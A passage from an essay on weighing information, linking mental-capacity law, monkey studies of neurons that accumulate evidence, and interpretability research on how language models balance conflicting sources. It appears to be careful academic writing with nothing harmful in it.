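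This is sensible advice for assessors, but it affects what the cases can show. In the narrow sense of understanding, the woman with the tumour may understand her situation without being able to weigh it. If understanding includes being able to apply what one knows, as it does on the view that it is an organised way of using information, she also understands her situation less well than another patient would. The cases show that people can grasp the content of information and still be unable to weigh it, which is consistent with all three views.

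They also reveal a problem with defining weighing by whether one consideration can outbalance another. A passage in one judgment describes a patient's compulsion to keep calories out of her body as "the card that trumps all others". If nothing could outbalance it, she isn't weighing food against anything. But perhaps nothing could outbalance a Jehovah's Witness's objection to a blood transfusion either, and the law allows an adult to refuse one on that ground. Courts also let people give a fact no weight. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* includes a judge's warning that assessing capacity by the merits of a decision would discriminate against people with unusual views.

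Kane and colleagues distinguish people who are unable to care about the relevant facts from people who apply values that an assessor doesn't share. The distinction is reasonable, but we can't detect it by changing the facts and watching the choices, as we could with the slime mould, because the patient and the Jehovah's Witness might both refuse every time. The assessor has to find out how each of them sees the facts they set aside.

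### Too much weight on what one does understand

Kim and colleagues also say that anyone who doesn't understand information can't use or weigh it. They think this is so obvious that an assessor who finds that someone doesn't understand the information has no need to add that they can't use or weigh it. In 2025, a tribunal in Tasmania similarly called understanding "a necessary foundation for using or weighing" information.

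Kane and colleagues quote a judgment that complicates the distinction between understanding and weighing. It describes a man who didn't understand all the relevant information and therefore "put too much weight on the factors that he did understand". When deciding where to live, he concentrated on the basic physical features of a home and didn't think enough about its location or cost.

Suppose he is choosing between two flats. The first has a bigger bedroom, which is worth 2 points to him. The second is close to his sister, which would be worth 3 if he understood what living far from her would be like. If he takes both into account, the second flat wins by 1. If he ignores the distance, the first wins by 2. He then seems to be giving the bedroom too much weight because he has nothing to set against it, but it is still worth 2 points.

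On this reading, the man weighs some information and fails to weigh the rest. He could still prefer a flat with a small bedroom and a garden to one with a large bedroom and no garden, which would be weighing, but his decision as a whole would be unsound because it left out something important. Kim and colleagues' claim fits this case if it applies to each piece of information separately, since what he didn't grasp counted for little or nothing. A person who misses some of the information can still weigh the rest. This may not matter to the court, because a person who can't weigh an important part of the relevant information can lack capacity even if he weighs the other parts.

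Gounder denies that one ability is a prerequisite for the other, and argues that an assessor should ask whether the person would be able to weigh the information if they did understand and accept it. The assessor could test this with a hypothetical case or a similar decision. For example, the man might be quite able to weigh distance against comfort when choosing a café. But Gounder accepts that people can't actually weigh information they don't understand, so the dispute with Kim and colleagues is only over what counts as having the ability.

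None of them considers whether information could affect a decision without the person understanding it. Courts would rarely notice if it did, because they learn how people weigh things largely by asking them to explain themselves. Siegel's customer in the post office, who did not know what made the clerk seem kind, could have told a court little.

### Choosing well before being able to say why

Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported what looked like a clear case of weighing without understanding in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Players turned over cards from four decks to win play money. In two of the decks every card won $100, but some cards also carried large fines, so ten cards lost $250 overall. In the other two every card won only $50, but the fines were smaller and ten cards made a profit of $250. Nobody told the players this. After 20 cards,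 and then after every ten, the experimenters asked them what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They also measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which rises with sweating.

The ten healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck while they still said they had no idea what was going on. By about the fiftieth card, they had a hunch that the bad decks were riskier. By about the eightieth, seven could explain why. The other three never could, but they also chose well. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals from the body guide people's choices before they know which choice is better.

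Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that such broad questions had missed much of what the players knew. For *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), they repeated the game with more precise questions. Players rated each deck, estimated its average win or loss, and said which one they would pick if they had to stay with it. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to account for the choice. They were more reliable at saying which decks were better than at choosing them.

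This removes most of the support for the claim that people chose well before knowing which decks were good, but it doesn't prove that their knowledge produced their choices. Answering such detailed questions every ten cards might lead players to work out things they would otherwise have missed, and people sometimes sincerely give reasons that played no part in what they did. A player can also know that one deck is worse without being able to say how dozens of wins and losses led her to think so. So it remains plausible that people can weigh evidence without being able to explain how they did it.

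Even the original result would not have shown weighing without any understanding, because every player knew what it means to win $100 or pay a fine. A defender of the taking condition could say that the players took each fine to count against the deck it came from and only lost track of the total. An experiment that showed people weighing information without understanding it would have to use information whose meaning they didn't know.

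Bechara and colleagues also tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. None of them sweated before choosing from a bad deck. Three worked out which decks were bad and said so, but kept choosing from them. Maia and McClelland's more precise questions don't undermine this result, since these three had already shown they knew which decks were bad. Their behaviour resembles the Law Commission's cases of people whose decisions are unconnected to what they understand. But the cause may have been simpler than missing bodily signals. The bad decks look better at first, so the patients may have had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay.

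### Advice as a measure of weighing

If weighing can fail while understanding is intact, it would be useful to measure it directly. In *Advice-taking as a bridge between decision neuroscience and mental capacity* (2019), van der Plas, David and Fleming suggest studying how people respond to advice. Assessors already pay attention to whether patients listen to doctors and relatives, and neuroscientists have models of how the brain adds up evidence for one option or another. In these models, advice can be treated as one more piece of evidence. Psychologists often measure its influence on a numerical estimate like this:

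weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a patient thinks an operation has a 40% chance of success, her surgeon says 80%, and she changes her estimate to 60%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the surgeon's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. A patient who ignores the surgeon gives the advice a weight of 0.

Van der Plas and colleagues distinguish people who change their minds in response to advice from people who only go along with it outwardly. A patient who says what the doctor wants to hear may seem to have weighed the advice even though it didn't change what she thinks. A low score can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can't distinguish an inability to take advice from a considered refusal to accept it. Sudiksha Thirumalesh would have scored close to 0 for her doctors' prognosis, but the Court of Appeal held that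 disbelief alone didn't show that she was unable to weigh it.

Varying the quality of the advice would be more informative. Someone who gives more weight to an adviser who is usually right than to one who guesses is responding to the quality of the advice, even if she gives both less weight than an assessor would. Someone who gives every adviser a weight of 0.5 is using the advice without accounting for its quality. Neither result would show that she understands the reasons behind the advice. A patient can sensibly rely on a surgeon's figure of 80% without knowing how the surgeon reached it, if she understands what the figure means and has grounds to trust the surgeon.

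### Brain scans and test scores in court

The Court of Protection makes little use of measurements like these. McWilliams, Fleming and colleagues read 408 judgments for *The Use of Neuroscience and Psychological Measurement in England's Court of Protection* (2020) and found structured tests of the mind or brain in only 50 cases. The most common were IQ tests and the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia. Witnesses or judges mentioned the results of brain scans or recordings of brain activity 21 times, but never as evidence of whether someone could understand, retain, use or weigh information. Only one case involved a standardised measure of capacity itself, and hardly any tests were aimed at using and weighing information.

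In one of the exceptions, a person with vascular dementia had given more than half a million pounds to a legal secretary. A psychologist used an intelligence test to argue that this person couldn't take in new knowledge and use it to decide, and other tests to show problems with reasoning. The judge found the psychologist's evidence the most convincing. But even these tests measured how well the person performed certain tasks, and didn't identify what in the brain did the weighing or had stopped doing it.

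Scans play such a small part partly because of the order of the legal questions. As King noted in Sudiksha's case, a court must first decide whether the person is able to make the decision, and only then whether an inability results from an impairment of the mind or brain. A scan can be good evidence of an impairment, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the person can weigh information, because people with similar damage may differ in what they can do. McWilliams and colleagues found no case in which anyone had used a measurement to show that the impairment caused the inability.

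They also warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from findings about groups. Even if a pattern of brain activity were common among people who couldn't weigh information, a particular patient might have that pattern and still be able to weigh it. Test scores have a similar problem. Results on the Mini-Mental State Examination closely matched clinicians' judgments of capacity in a study at a general hospital, but only weakly in one at a psychiatric hospital. To discover such a brain pattern in the first place, researchers would need some other way to tell who can weigh information, which means seeing what people do with the information they have.

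## Whether a weighing mechanism can be found in the brain

Neuroscientists who work with monkeys can decide in advance how much each piece of information should count and record single neurons while the animal makes up its mind, neither of which an expert witness can do with a patient. In some experiments they have also silenced neurons with a drug to see whether the decisions change. They have found neurons whose activity closely follows the total weight of the evidence, but it has been much harder to show that those neurons do the weighing.

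### Adding up shapes

In Yang and Shadlen's experiment, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen, with a red target on one side and a green target on the other. Four shapes appeared near the centre, one every half second. They then vanished, and after a short delay the monkey looked at one of the targets and sometimes got a drink as a reward. A computer had picked each shape at random from a set of ten. Eight of these had weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in favour of red or of green. Each of the other two guaranteed the reward for one colour, unless the other cancelled it out.

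The weights of the four shapes added up to the log-odds that the red target would be rewarded. When the shapes had the same weights as the four facts about the patient with a suspected clot, red was rewarded 86% of the time, and a monkey that chose it got nothing the other 14%.

Four draws from ten shapes can give 715 different combinations if order is ignored. Yang and Shadlen argue that this is too many to memorise, so the monkeys must have combined what they had learned about each shape. The number doesn't quite prove this, because each monkey had about 130,000 practice trials with four shapes and so saw the average combination about 180 times. But one trial reveals little about how often a combination leads to a reward, and a monkey that memorised the combinations would have to keep hundreds of separate records of wins and losses. The monkeys had also learned the shapes one at a time,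 and they were willing to do the full task after only a week or two of practice with two and three shapes. The best evidence against memorising is that their neurons responded to each shape as it appeared, rather than only after the set was complete.

### Neurons that follow the total

Yang and Shadlen recorded 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, a region toward the back of the brain. Each of these neurons keeps firing while a monkey prepares to look at a particular part of the scene. The experimenters placed one target in that part and kept the shapes and the other target outside it.

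The neurons fired faster as the evidence for that target grew and more slowly as it shrank. The unit of evidence is the ban, which multiplies the odds by ten. After the first shape, firing changed by an average of 1.4 spikes a second for each ban, and after the later shapes it changed by 2.4 to 2.6. For the later shapes, then,

firing rate ≈ baseline + 2.5 × log₁₀ (odds that this target will pay).

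A final shape with a weight of 0.9 in favour of the target would add a little over 2 spikes a second. An early shape changes the log-odds less, because later shapes may outweigh it. The same shape shown first moves the log-odds by only 0.32 on average.

The neurons' firing depended on which target a shape counted for, not on what the shape looked like. The experiment could separate the two because the target in each neuron's part of the scene was randomly red or green, so the same shape sometimes counted for that target and sometimes against it.

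A more serious worry was that the firing might have reflected only the monkey's choice of eye movement. LIP neurons fire more before a movement to their part of the scene, and monkeys more often choose a target that has strong evidence in its favour. Yang and Shadlen therefore divided the trials by the monkey's final choice and subtracted the average firing for that choice. The remaining firing still rose with the evidence, by 1.4 spikes a second per ban after the first shape and 0.6 after the fourth. So even when the monkey made the same eye movement, the neurons had fired faster if the evidence for it was stronger.

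While the shapes were appearing, firing varied less from trial to trial than it would have if the monkey had favoured one target completely at each moment and switched sides when a new shape appeared. Such switching could also look like a medium firing rate, because averaging over many trials would mix high and low rates. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* describes later recordings of many neurons at once, which let researchers follow the build-up of evidence within single decisions, without averaging.

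When a monkey gave a shape too much or too little weight, the neurons' firing tended to follow the monkey's own weight. And when a neuron fired one spike a second faster than the evidence predicted, the monkey's choices shifted about as much as they would have with an extra 0.1 ban of evidence. This connects the firing with the monkey's weighing as well as with the experimenters' calculations. But Yang and Shadlen would have got similar results by using the monkeys' own weights throughout, so nobody can say exactly which quantity the neurons represent.

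### Whether the total is worked out there

A neuron's activity could track the total because other neurons computed it and passed it on. Zhang, Yin and Yang (2022), in *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex*, looked for the steps that must come before the adding. They gave each shape a colour, and its weight applied to the target of that colour, so the same triangle might favour the red target when it was red and the green target when it was green. The monkeys had to combine a shape's weight with its colour before adding it to the total.

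Zhang and colleagues recorded 207 LIP neurons in two monkeys. About 0.2 seconds after a shape appeared, the firing reflected the shape's own weight, regardless of which target it favoured. By their estimate, the firing took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to reflect the evidence for one target over the other. They argue that there would be no reason for the earlier signal to appear in LIP if LIP only received a finished total.

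This is suggestive, but another area could send LIP both signals. There should also be a step in between, such as checking whether the shape's colour matches the target's. Zhang and colleagues found a signal for this match in 47 of 115 neurons in one monkey but in only 2 of 92 in the other. They rightly point out that if monkeys choose differently when LIP is silenced, LIP affects their choices, but it may only be passing on a total that another area calculated.

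### Silencing the neurons

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether LIP affects choices at all. Two monkeys watched seven brief pulses of motion and reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion.

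The monkeys' choices varied from trial to trial even when the motion was identical, and Katz and colleagues measured how well each neuron's firing predicted them. This measure, called choice probability, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. It averaged 0.70 for LIP neurons and 0.54 for MT neurons, so anyone judging by correlation would have expected LIP to matter more.

The researchers then infused muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing part of MT made the monkeys 68.5% less sensitive to the direction of motion. Silencing part of LIP, in 21 sessions, made them 3.7% less sensitive, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. It didn't make them favour either target or rely more on the early or the late pulses. Electrodes beside the infusion showed that the drug had stopped the neurons from firing. In a separate task where the monkeys could choose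 either target freely, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced tissue about 9% less often.

In the motion task, then, LIP seemed to track decisions without affecting them, like the amber lamp on the hospital computer. The other explanation was that LIP normally contributes, but other areas had taken over its work. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, but performance didn't change in a way that suggested recovery, within or across sessions. To make it harder for the other hemisphere to help, they also placed both targets on the side of the scene that the silenced hemisphere deals with, and still found no clear effect.

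### A bias that faded

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, got a different result by silencing about one and a half times as much tissue. They silenced LIP in one hemisphere in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80% to 100% of the time when the other was. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the 500th. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

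The silenced neurons had not recovered. When offered a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys were still much more likely than usual to take the one on the unaffected side. So the monkeys had recovered only in the task they were practising, presumably because neurons elsewhere had taken over. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which neurons these were, but they may have been in the rest of LIP, in the LIP of the other hemisphere, or in other areas whose neurons behave similarly.

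Jeurissen and colleagues sum up the lesson as "causation does not imply necessity". A brain area can contribute to decisions even if they go on normally after it is silenced, because other areas may have taken over its role by the time the decisions are tested. The null result in LIP therefore doesn't rule out a contribution. Positive results also need careful interpretation, because silencing one area can disrupt another that decisions depend on.

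If defenders of the claim that LIP contributes could blame every null result on unobserved compensation, the claim could become impossible to refute. Jeurissen and colleagues avoid this problem because they saw the bias appear and then fade. They think Katz and colleagues missed it by silencing too few of the relevant neurons and using motion so conspicuous that the monkeys may not have needed to add it up over time. The first explanation has some support, since larger doses produced larger biases in the fourth monkey, whose neurons Jeurissen and colleagues silenced by a different method. The second is weaker, since Katz and colleagues also found no impairment in a few sessions with the usual moving dots.

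Silencing LIP clearly made the monkeys prefer one side, but it had an inconsistent effect on their sensitivity to the evidence, which would be expected to fall if the weighing had been disrupted. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the preference to a change in prior probability, which in the log-odds sum would change the starting point and leave the weights as they were. They add that the other hemisphere's LIP was intact and carries evidence about both targets, which could explain why sensitivity mostly survived. The result is therefore good evidence that LIP affects decisions but weaker evidence that it weighs anything. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* describes another silencing study, which gives more support to weighing because LIP contributed more to evaluating what the monkey saw than to selecting the movement. Neither Katz and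 colleagues nor Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP during the shapes task, where the weights are known exactly.

### Decision signals with no effect

Some activity that predicts a choice may not influence it, even in an area that the decision depends on. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this activity from activity that does influence the choice by reanalysing 14 recording sessions from four monkeys. Two had judged motion during recordings from MT, and two had judged patterns during recordings from V4, a visual area that responds to form.

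The method relies on the difference between a neuron's spikes, which carry its output to other neurons, and the local field potential, the fluctuating voltage in the surrounding tissue. The voltage partly reflects the input that neurons receive, so it continues after muscimol has stopped the spikes. If the voltage still predicts the monkey's choice when the local neurons can't send output, the predictive part of the voltage can't be influencing the choice through those neurons.

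Hou and colleagues divided the voltage by frequency and measured how well each part predicted choices, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

| Frequency of the fluctuations | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 cycles a second | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 cycles a second | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The predictions were only slightly better than chance, but the difference between the two rows is clear. The faster fluctuations stopped predicting choices once the spikes had stopped, as expected if they reflect signals that help produce the decision. The slower ones predicted choices about as well as before. They may reflect signals returning from areas where the decision forms, or noise that these neurons share with others. Even slower fluctuations, below 30 cycles a second, partly reflected whether the monkey had received a reward on the previous trial.

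The evidence that the slower signal was not causal is stronger than the evidence that the faster signal was causal. Fast fluctuations closely follow the spikes, so the silencing would remove any signal the spikes carried, whether or not it had influenced the choice. The faster signal likely had a causal role, because the monkeys also performed worse after the silencing. Hou and colleagues also point out that signals coming back from later areas can sometimes help drive a decision.

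Researchers have often tried to use timing to separate causes from effects, assuming that activity that helps produce a decision comes before activity that reflects it. That would not have worked here, because all the signals began to predict the choice roughly a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, with no reliable difference in timing.

### How the weighing stops

A decision-maker that can wait for more evidence also needs a way to stop waiting. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, had monkeys watch a sequence of symbols and found that a threshold on the evidence carried by neurons could explain both what the monkeys chose and when. The nurse's scoring sheet also has a threshold. The threshold is separate from the total, and different parts of the brain could supply them.

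Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, located the threshold, at least in part, in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. They recorded from it and LIP simultaneously while two monkeys judged moving dots and answered when they were ready. Activity in the two areas looked alike when averaged over many trials. On single trials, however, LIP activity drifted irregularly up or down, as a running total of noisy evidence would, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts. A large burst usually came about 0.15 seconds before the eye movement that ended the decision.

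Stine and colleagues then silenced part of the colliculus on one side. If this made it harder to reach the threshold for one target, the monkeys should choose that target less often and take longer to choose it. They should also become more sensitive to the motion, because they would be deciding on more evidence. All three happened. Choices of that target took 0.18 seconds longer, and slower eye movements could explain only about 0.05 seconds of that. In a model fitted to the choices, the threshold rose by 32%, compared with 7% after an injection of salt water. LIP neurons also reached a higher firing rate before the monkey answered, 26.4 spikes a second instead of 20.6.

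This is the most convincing causal evidence of the group, because the hypothesis predicted a specific and unusual pattern, in which the monkey becomes slower but more sensitive. Drowsiness would also slow a monkey, but wouldn't make it more sensitive. The higher threshold didn't fully explain the results, and the model also had to include a shift in the evidence itself toward the other target, so the colliculus may do more than decide when to stop.

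Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated stopping from choosing in another way. Their monkeys looked at a neutral blue target as soon as they had decided, and reported the direction of motion only later. Among 3,566 LIP neurons, largely separate groups signaled when the monkey would stop (the "when" group) and what it had decided (the "what" group). In the usual task a single eye movement reports both, which would hide this division. Activity in the "what" group increasingly predicted later activity in the "when" group, as one would expect if both drew on the same build-up of evidence. The experiment only recorded neural activity, so it can't show that one group drives the other.

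In *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* (2024), Branam, Gold and Ding electrically stimulated a small structure deep in the brain and found that it also plays a causal role. Researchers have therefore established that a quantity in the brain behaves like summed evidence, that several connected areas carry it, and that the network can work around a part that is silenced. This could still be a mechanism for weighing, since the parts of a mechanism don't have to be in one place. But the account lacks an essential step, because Yang and Shadlen say they don't know how the brain turns the sight of a shape into a number of bans.

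### What the monkeys may understand about the shapes

Computer models suggest how the missing step could work. Soltani and Wang showed in a simulation that if rewards change the strength of connections between neurons, those connections can come to reflect how often a cue leads to a reward. Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2015), in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, used a related idea to train small artificial networks on the whole shapes task. The networks learned only from rewards. Each had just seven units between its inputs and outputs, and four of those units could hold a running total.

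Of 100 networks, 99 learned to choose the better target at least 85% of the time. They typically needed about 55,000 trials, fewer than the monkeys. After training, the activity of the memory units rose or fell with the log-odds, much as firing did in LIP. The strengths of the connections from the shapes generally matched the shapes' weights.

Few people would say that seven units understand what a shape means. If the units don't, then finding the same pattern in a monkey's neurons can't show that the monkey does. Someone who sees understanding as an organised way of using information might credit the network with a tiny amount of it, just as they might credit the network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. But all this network can do with a shape is add its weight to a total.

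The monkeys may be able to do more than add up evidence. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) found that the LIP neurons that represent a forming decision about motion also encode how certain the monkey is of it. The same total may therefore be used both to make a decision and to judge its certainty. In Zhang and colleagues' task, the monkeys treated a shape as evidence for red or for green depending on its colour, much as a doctor reads a normal heart rate differently in a patient who takes a beta-blocker. But they had learned this through long training on that task, and one never learned the shapes with negative weights well.

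Boghossian would still want to know whether the monkey takes a triangle to support choosing red. The recordings can't show this, because the firing rate could change by the same 2.5 spikes a second per ban whether the monkey saw the triangle as a reason or only felt drawn to red.

A new kind of test would reveal more about understanding as organised use. Suppose the triangle stopped predicting anything whenever the screen had a blue border. A monkey with nothing but trained connections would have to learn this slowly, then again for the square. A monkey that understood the shapes as signs might find that the border made several of them useless and then ignore the rest as soon as it saw blue. The experimenters could also record LIP, but they would learn from the monkey's first few choices whether it had extended the rule to the remaining shapes.

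## Whether a weighing mechanism can be found in a language model

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision with one part of the model changed, which they can't do with a monkey. They have used this method to look for the parts that settle a conflict between two sources, lead from symptoms to a diagnosis, or complete a sum. Some of the parts they found clearly affect decisions. But most of their explanations cover only some of a model's behaviour, and several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

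### Four ways to study one decision

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London, then asks for the capital of France. The correct answer is London if the prompt also tells the model to rely only on that statement, and Paris if it tells the model to ignore it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) used pairs of prompts like these to find which of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1 8B determine whether it answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training.

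Probing, the method that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, means reading a quantity off a model's inner activity. Here a researcher could train a probe to identify which instruction the prompt contained from the activity in one layer. Even if the probe succeeded, the model might not use that information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a direction in models' activity that matched what the evidence in the prompt supported even when the models' yes-or-no answers didn't. The direction was easy to read, but it could not be used to flip the answer.

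Patching means copying activity from one run into another. Minder and colleagues saved the activity from the "ignore" prompt, then ran the "rely" prompt and overwrote the output of attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, with the saved version. Doing this at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from London to Paris, and copying in the other direction changed it from Paris to London. The activity there must therefore carry the difference between the two instructions and affect the answer.

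Patching reveals nothing about parts that behave the same way in both runs, such as any that detect that the question is about France. If patching a part doesn't change the output, that is also only weak evidence that the part doesn't matter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that changing one place at a time can't reveal a pathway that responds only to coordinated changes in several places.

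Ablation means deleting a part of the model, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. If deleting a part changes the model's answer from London to Paris, that part probably helped to produce London. If the model produces nonsense, the deletion may simply have disrupted the model. If nothing changes, other parts may have taken over, as they seem to have done in the monkeys.

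Researchers use tracing to try to follow the whole path from input to answer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is necessary because a list of what a model represents doesn't explain how the model combines those things across its layers. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the model that produces some behaviour. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by deleting everything else and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. If most of it remains, the circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, though another circuit might be enough too.

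### A direction that switches between sources

Layers 12 to 16 seem to determine which source Llama will follow before it has retrieved the answer. When Minder and colleagues patched these layers to make the model follow the prompt, the probability of London stayed low until after layer 24. They therefore looked for a single direction in the activity of layer 16 that encoded the choice. They found it through training, adjusting the direction until swapping only the activity along it between two runs also swapped the answers.

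They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activity by hand:

new activity = old activity without its part along the direction + c × direction

Minder and colleagues used c = 6 to get the prompt's answer and c = −6 to get the answer the model had learned in training. A version of the model they had trained further on this task gave both answers correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when given written instructions instead. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the standard chat version, which did much worse with written instructions. In the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, it failed completely unless the prompt included worked examples. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

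Changing one quantity in one layer has an impressively large effect, but this looks more like a switch between two sources than a way of weighing them, because each test required the model to follow one source completely. If the direction set a balance, an intermediate value of c should make the model follow a well-supported statement in the prompt but not a poorly supported one. The experiment also doesn't show that an unaltered model uses this direction to settle a conflict when nobody has told it which source to prefer. The models did better when they could copy the answer from the prompt than when they had to work it out from a false statement such as 5 + 1 = 8.

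Later work has made a single general switch look less likely. Attention consists of many units called heads. Earlier researchers had labelled some heads as promoting the prompt's answer and others as promoting the learned one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads swapped these roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two things a model had learned, and traced them to the last few layers in all four models it tested. It tentatively suggests that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the most strongly activated circuit determines the answer.

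*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found something like Minder and colleagues' direction in four model families. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a few attention heads select an option and copy its identity toward the output. A one-dimensional feature guides the selection, and persuasive text earlier in the prompt can change that feature.

### How much the first answer counts

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) comes closer to studying weighing itself. Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and the prompt includes a calculator's report that the answer is 137. Kawada and Kellis measured the model's probability for each answer without any report, then measured it again after showing the model a value. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, nine of which did the main arithmetic tests.

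Their account resembles the log-odds sum for the patient with a suspected clot, with one extra number, w:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the report

The odds compare the reported value with the correct one. In the standard sum, w is 1, so the initial odds count in full. Suppose the model initially favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, so the log₁₀ odds on 137 are −2, and the report adds 1.5. With w = 1, the total is −0.5, so the model still favours 127 by about 3 to 1. With w = 0.4, the total is +0.7, so the model favours 137 by 5 to 1.

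In the nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 overall. It was always lower when the report came from a tool than when it came from a user, as in these six models.

| Model | w for a user's report | w for a tool's report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

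In all but one of these models, a strong enough initial preference can outweigh a tool's report, so they weigh one against the other. The exception, Gemma-4-E4B, gives its initial preference no weight when the report comes from a tool.

Kawada and Kellis treat any w below 1 as a departure from rational updating, but whether it is one depends on what mistakes the source makes. If a calculator tended to make the same mistakes as the model, a wrong answer that was already probable under the model would be weaker evidence than an improbable one, and a w below 1 could be reasonable.

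The equation also predicts that later reports count for more. When a second report arrives, the model multiplies its current log-odds, which include the first report's contribution, by w. With w = 0.4, an earlier contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.4, while a later contribution of 1 counts in full. Kawada and Kellis found this effect. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found order effects of 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points in two newer Qwen models. A control change to the prompt that added no evidence cut these to 16.0 and 11.7 points, so the weights depend heavily on how the prompt presents the evidence.

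To find out how a report reaches the answer, Kawada and Kellis patched Llama-3.1-8B on 108 sums. The answer depended mainly on activity at the reported number until about layer 25 of 32, and after that mainly on activity at the position where the model was about to write its answer. In Qwen3-8B, the change came at about layer 29 of 36.

They also stopped later tokens from drawing information from the reported number in Llama's layers 20 to 28. The reported number's probability fell to about a quarter of its previous value, close to its level without any report. Blocking randomly chosen tokens instead changed it by less than 1%. The initial preference was therefore still present while the report was shifting the answer. In seven models, blocking the reported number at a similar depth removed 39% to 71% of the report's effect, so this route explains roughly half of it. These experiments show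 where the report enters the decision, but they don't identify the parts of the model that set w.

Kawada and Kellis also found information that one model used and another did not. The last digits alone show that the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so the false report of 137 passes this check, while 138 would fail. Using the activity of either Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, a probe could predict whether a value passed, scoring 0.84 for Llama and 0.75 for Gemma, compared with about 0.47 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Pushing Gemma's activity along the corresponding direction raised its acceptance of reported values from 37% to 53%, but doing the same to Llama had almost no effect.

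Judging by a probe alone, Llama would have seemed to use the check at least as much as Gemma. Llama might still use the information through some other direction, although Kawada and Kellis tried layers throughout the network. A more extreme case came from logic puzzles, where Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when asked to check them but adopted every one when the same solutions were presented as suggestions.

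### From symptoms to a question

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a decision much closer to the invented hospital case. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not mentioned in the prompt.

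They traced the path to this answer in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement for part of the model, which approximately reproduced its activity using 30 million features. Many of these features stood for something recognisable, such as a symptom.
2. For this one prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They took the model's attention patterns as given and added correction terms wherever the replacement didn't match the original.
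3. They removed the minor connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.
4. They suppressed one of the groups in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

In the diagram, the features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated features for both pre-eclampsia and rival diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms that would confirm it. Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnoses.

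This looks very much like weighing, but the experiment tested only part of the diagram. It showed that the pre-eclampsia features drive the model's choice of question. The unequal contributions of pregnancy and blood pressure come from the replacement model, and nobody checked them by changing those features in the original model. A direct test would gradually weaken the pregnancy features to find when the other findings make the model favor gallbladder disease.

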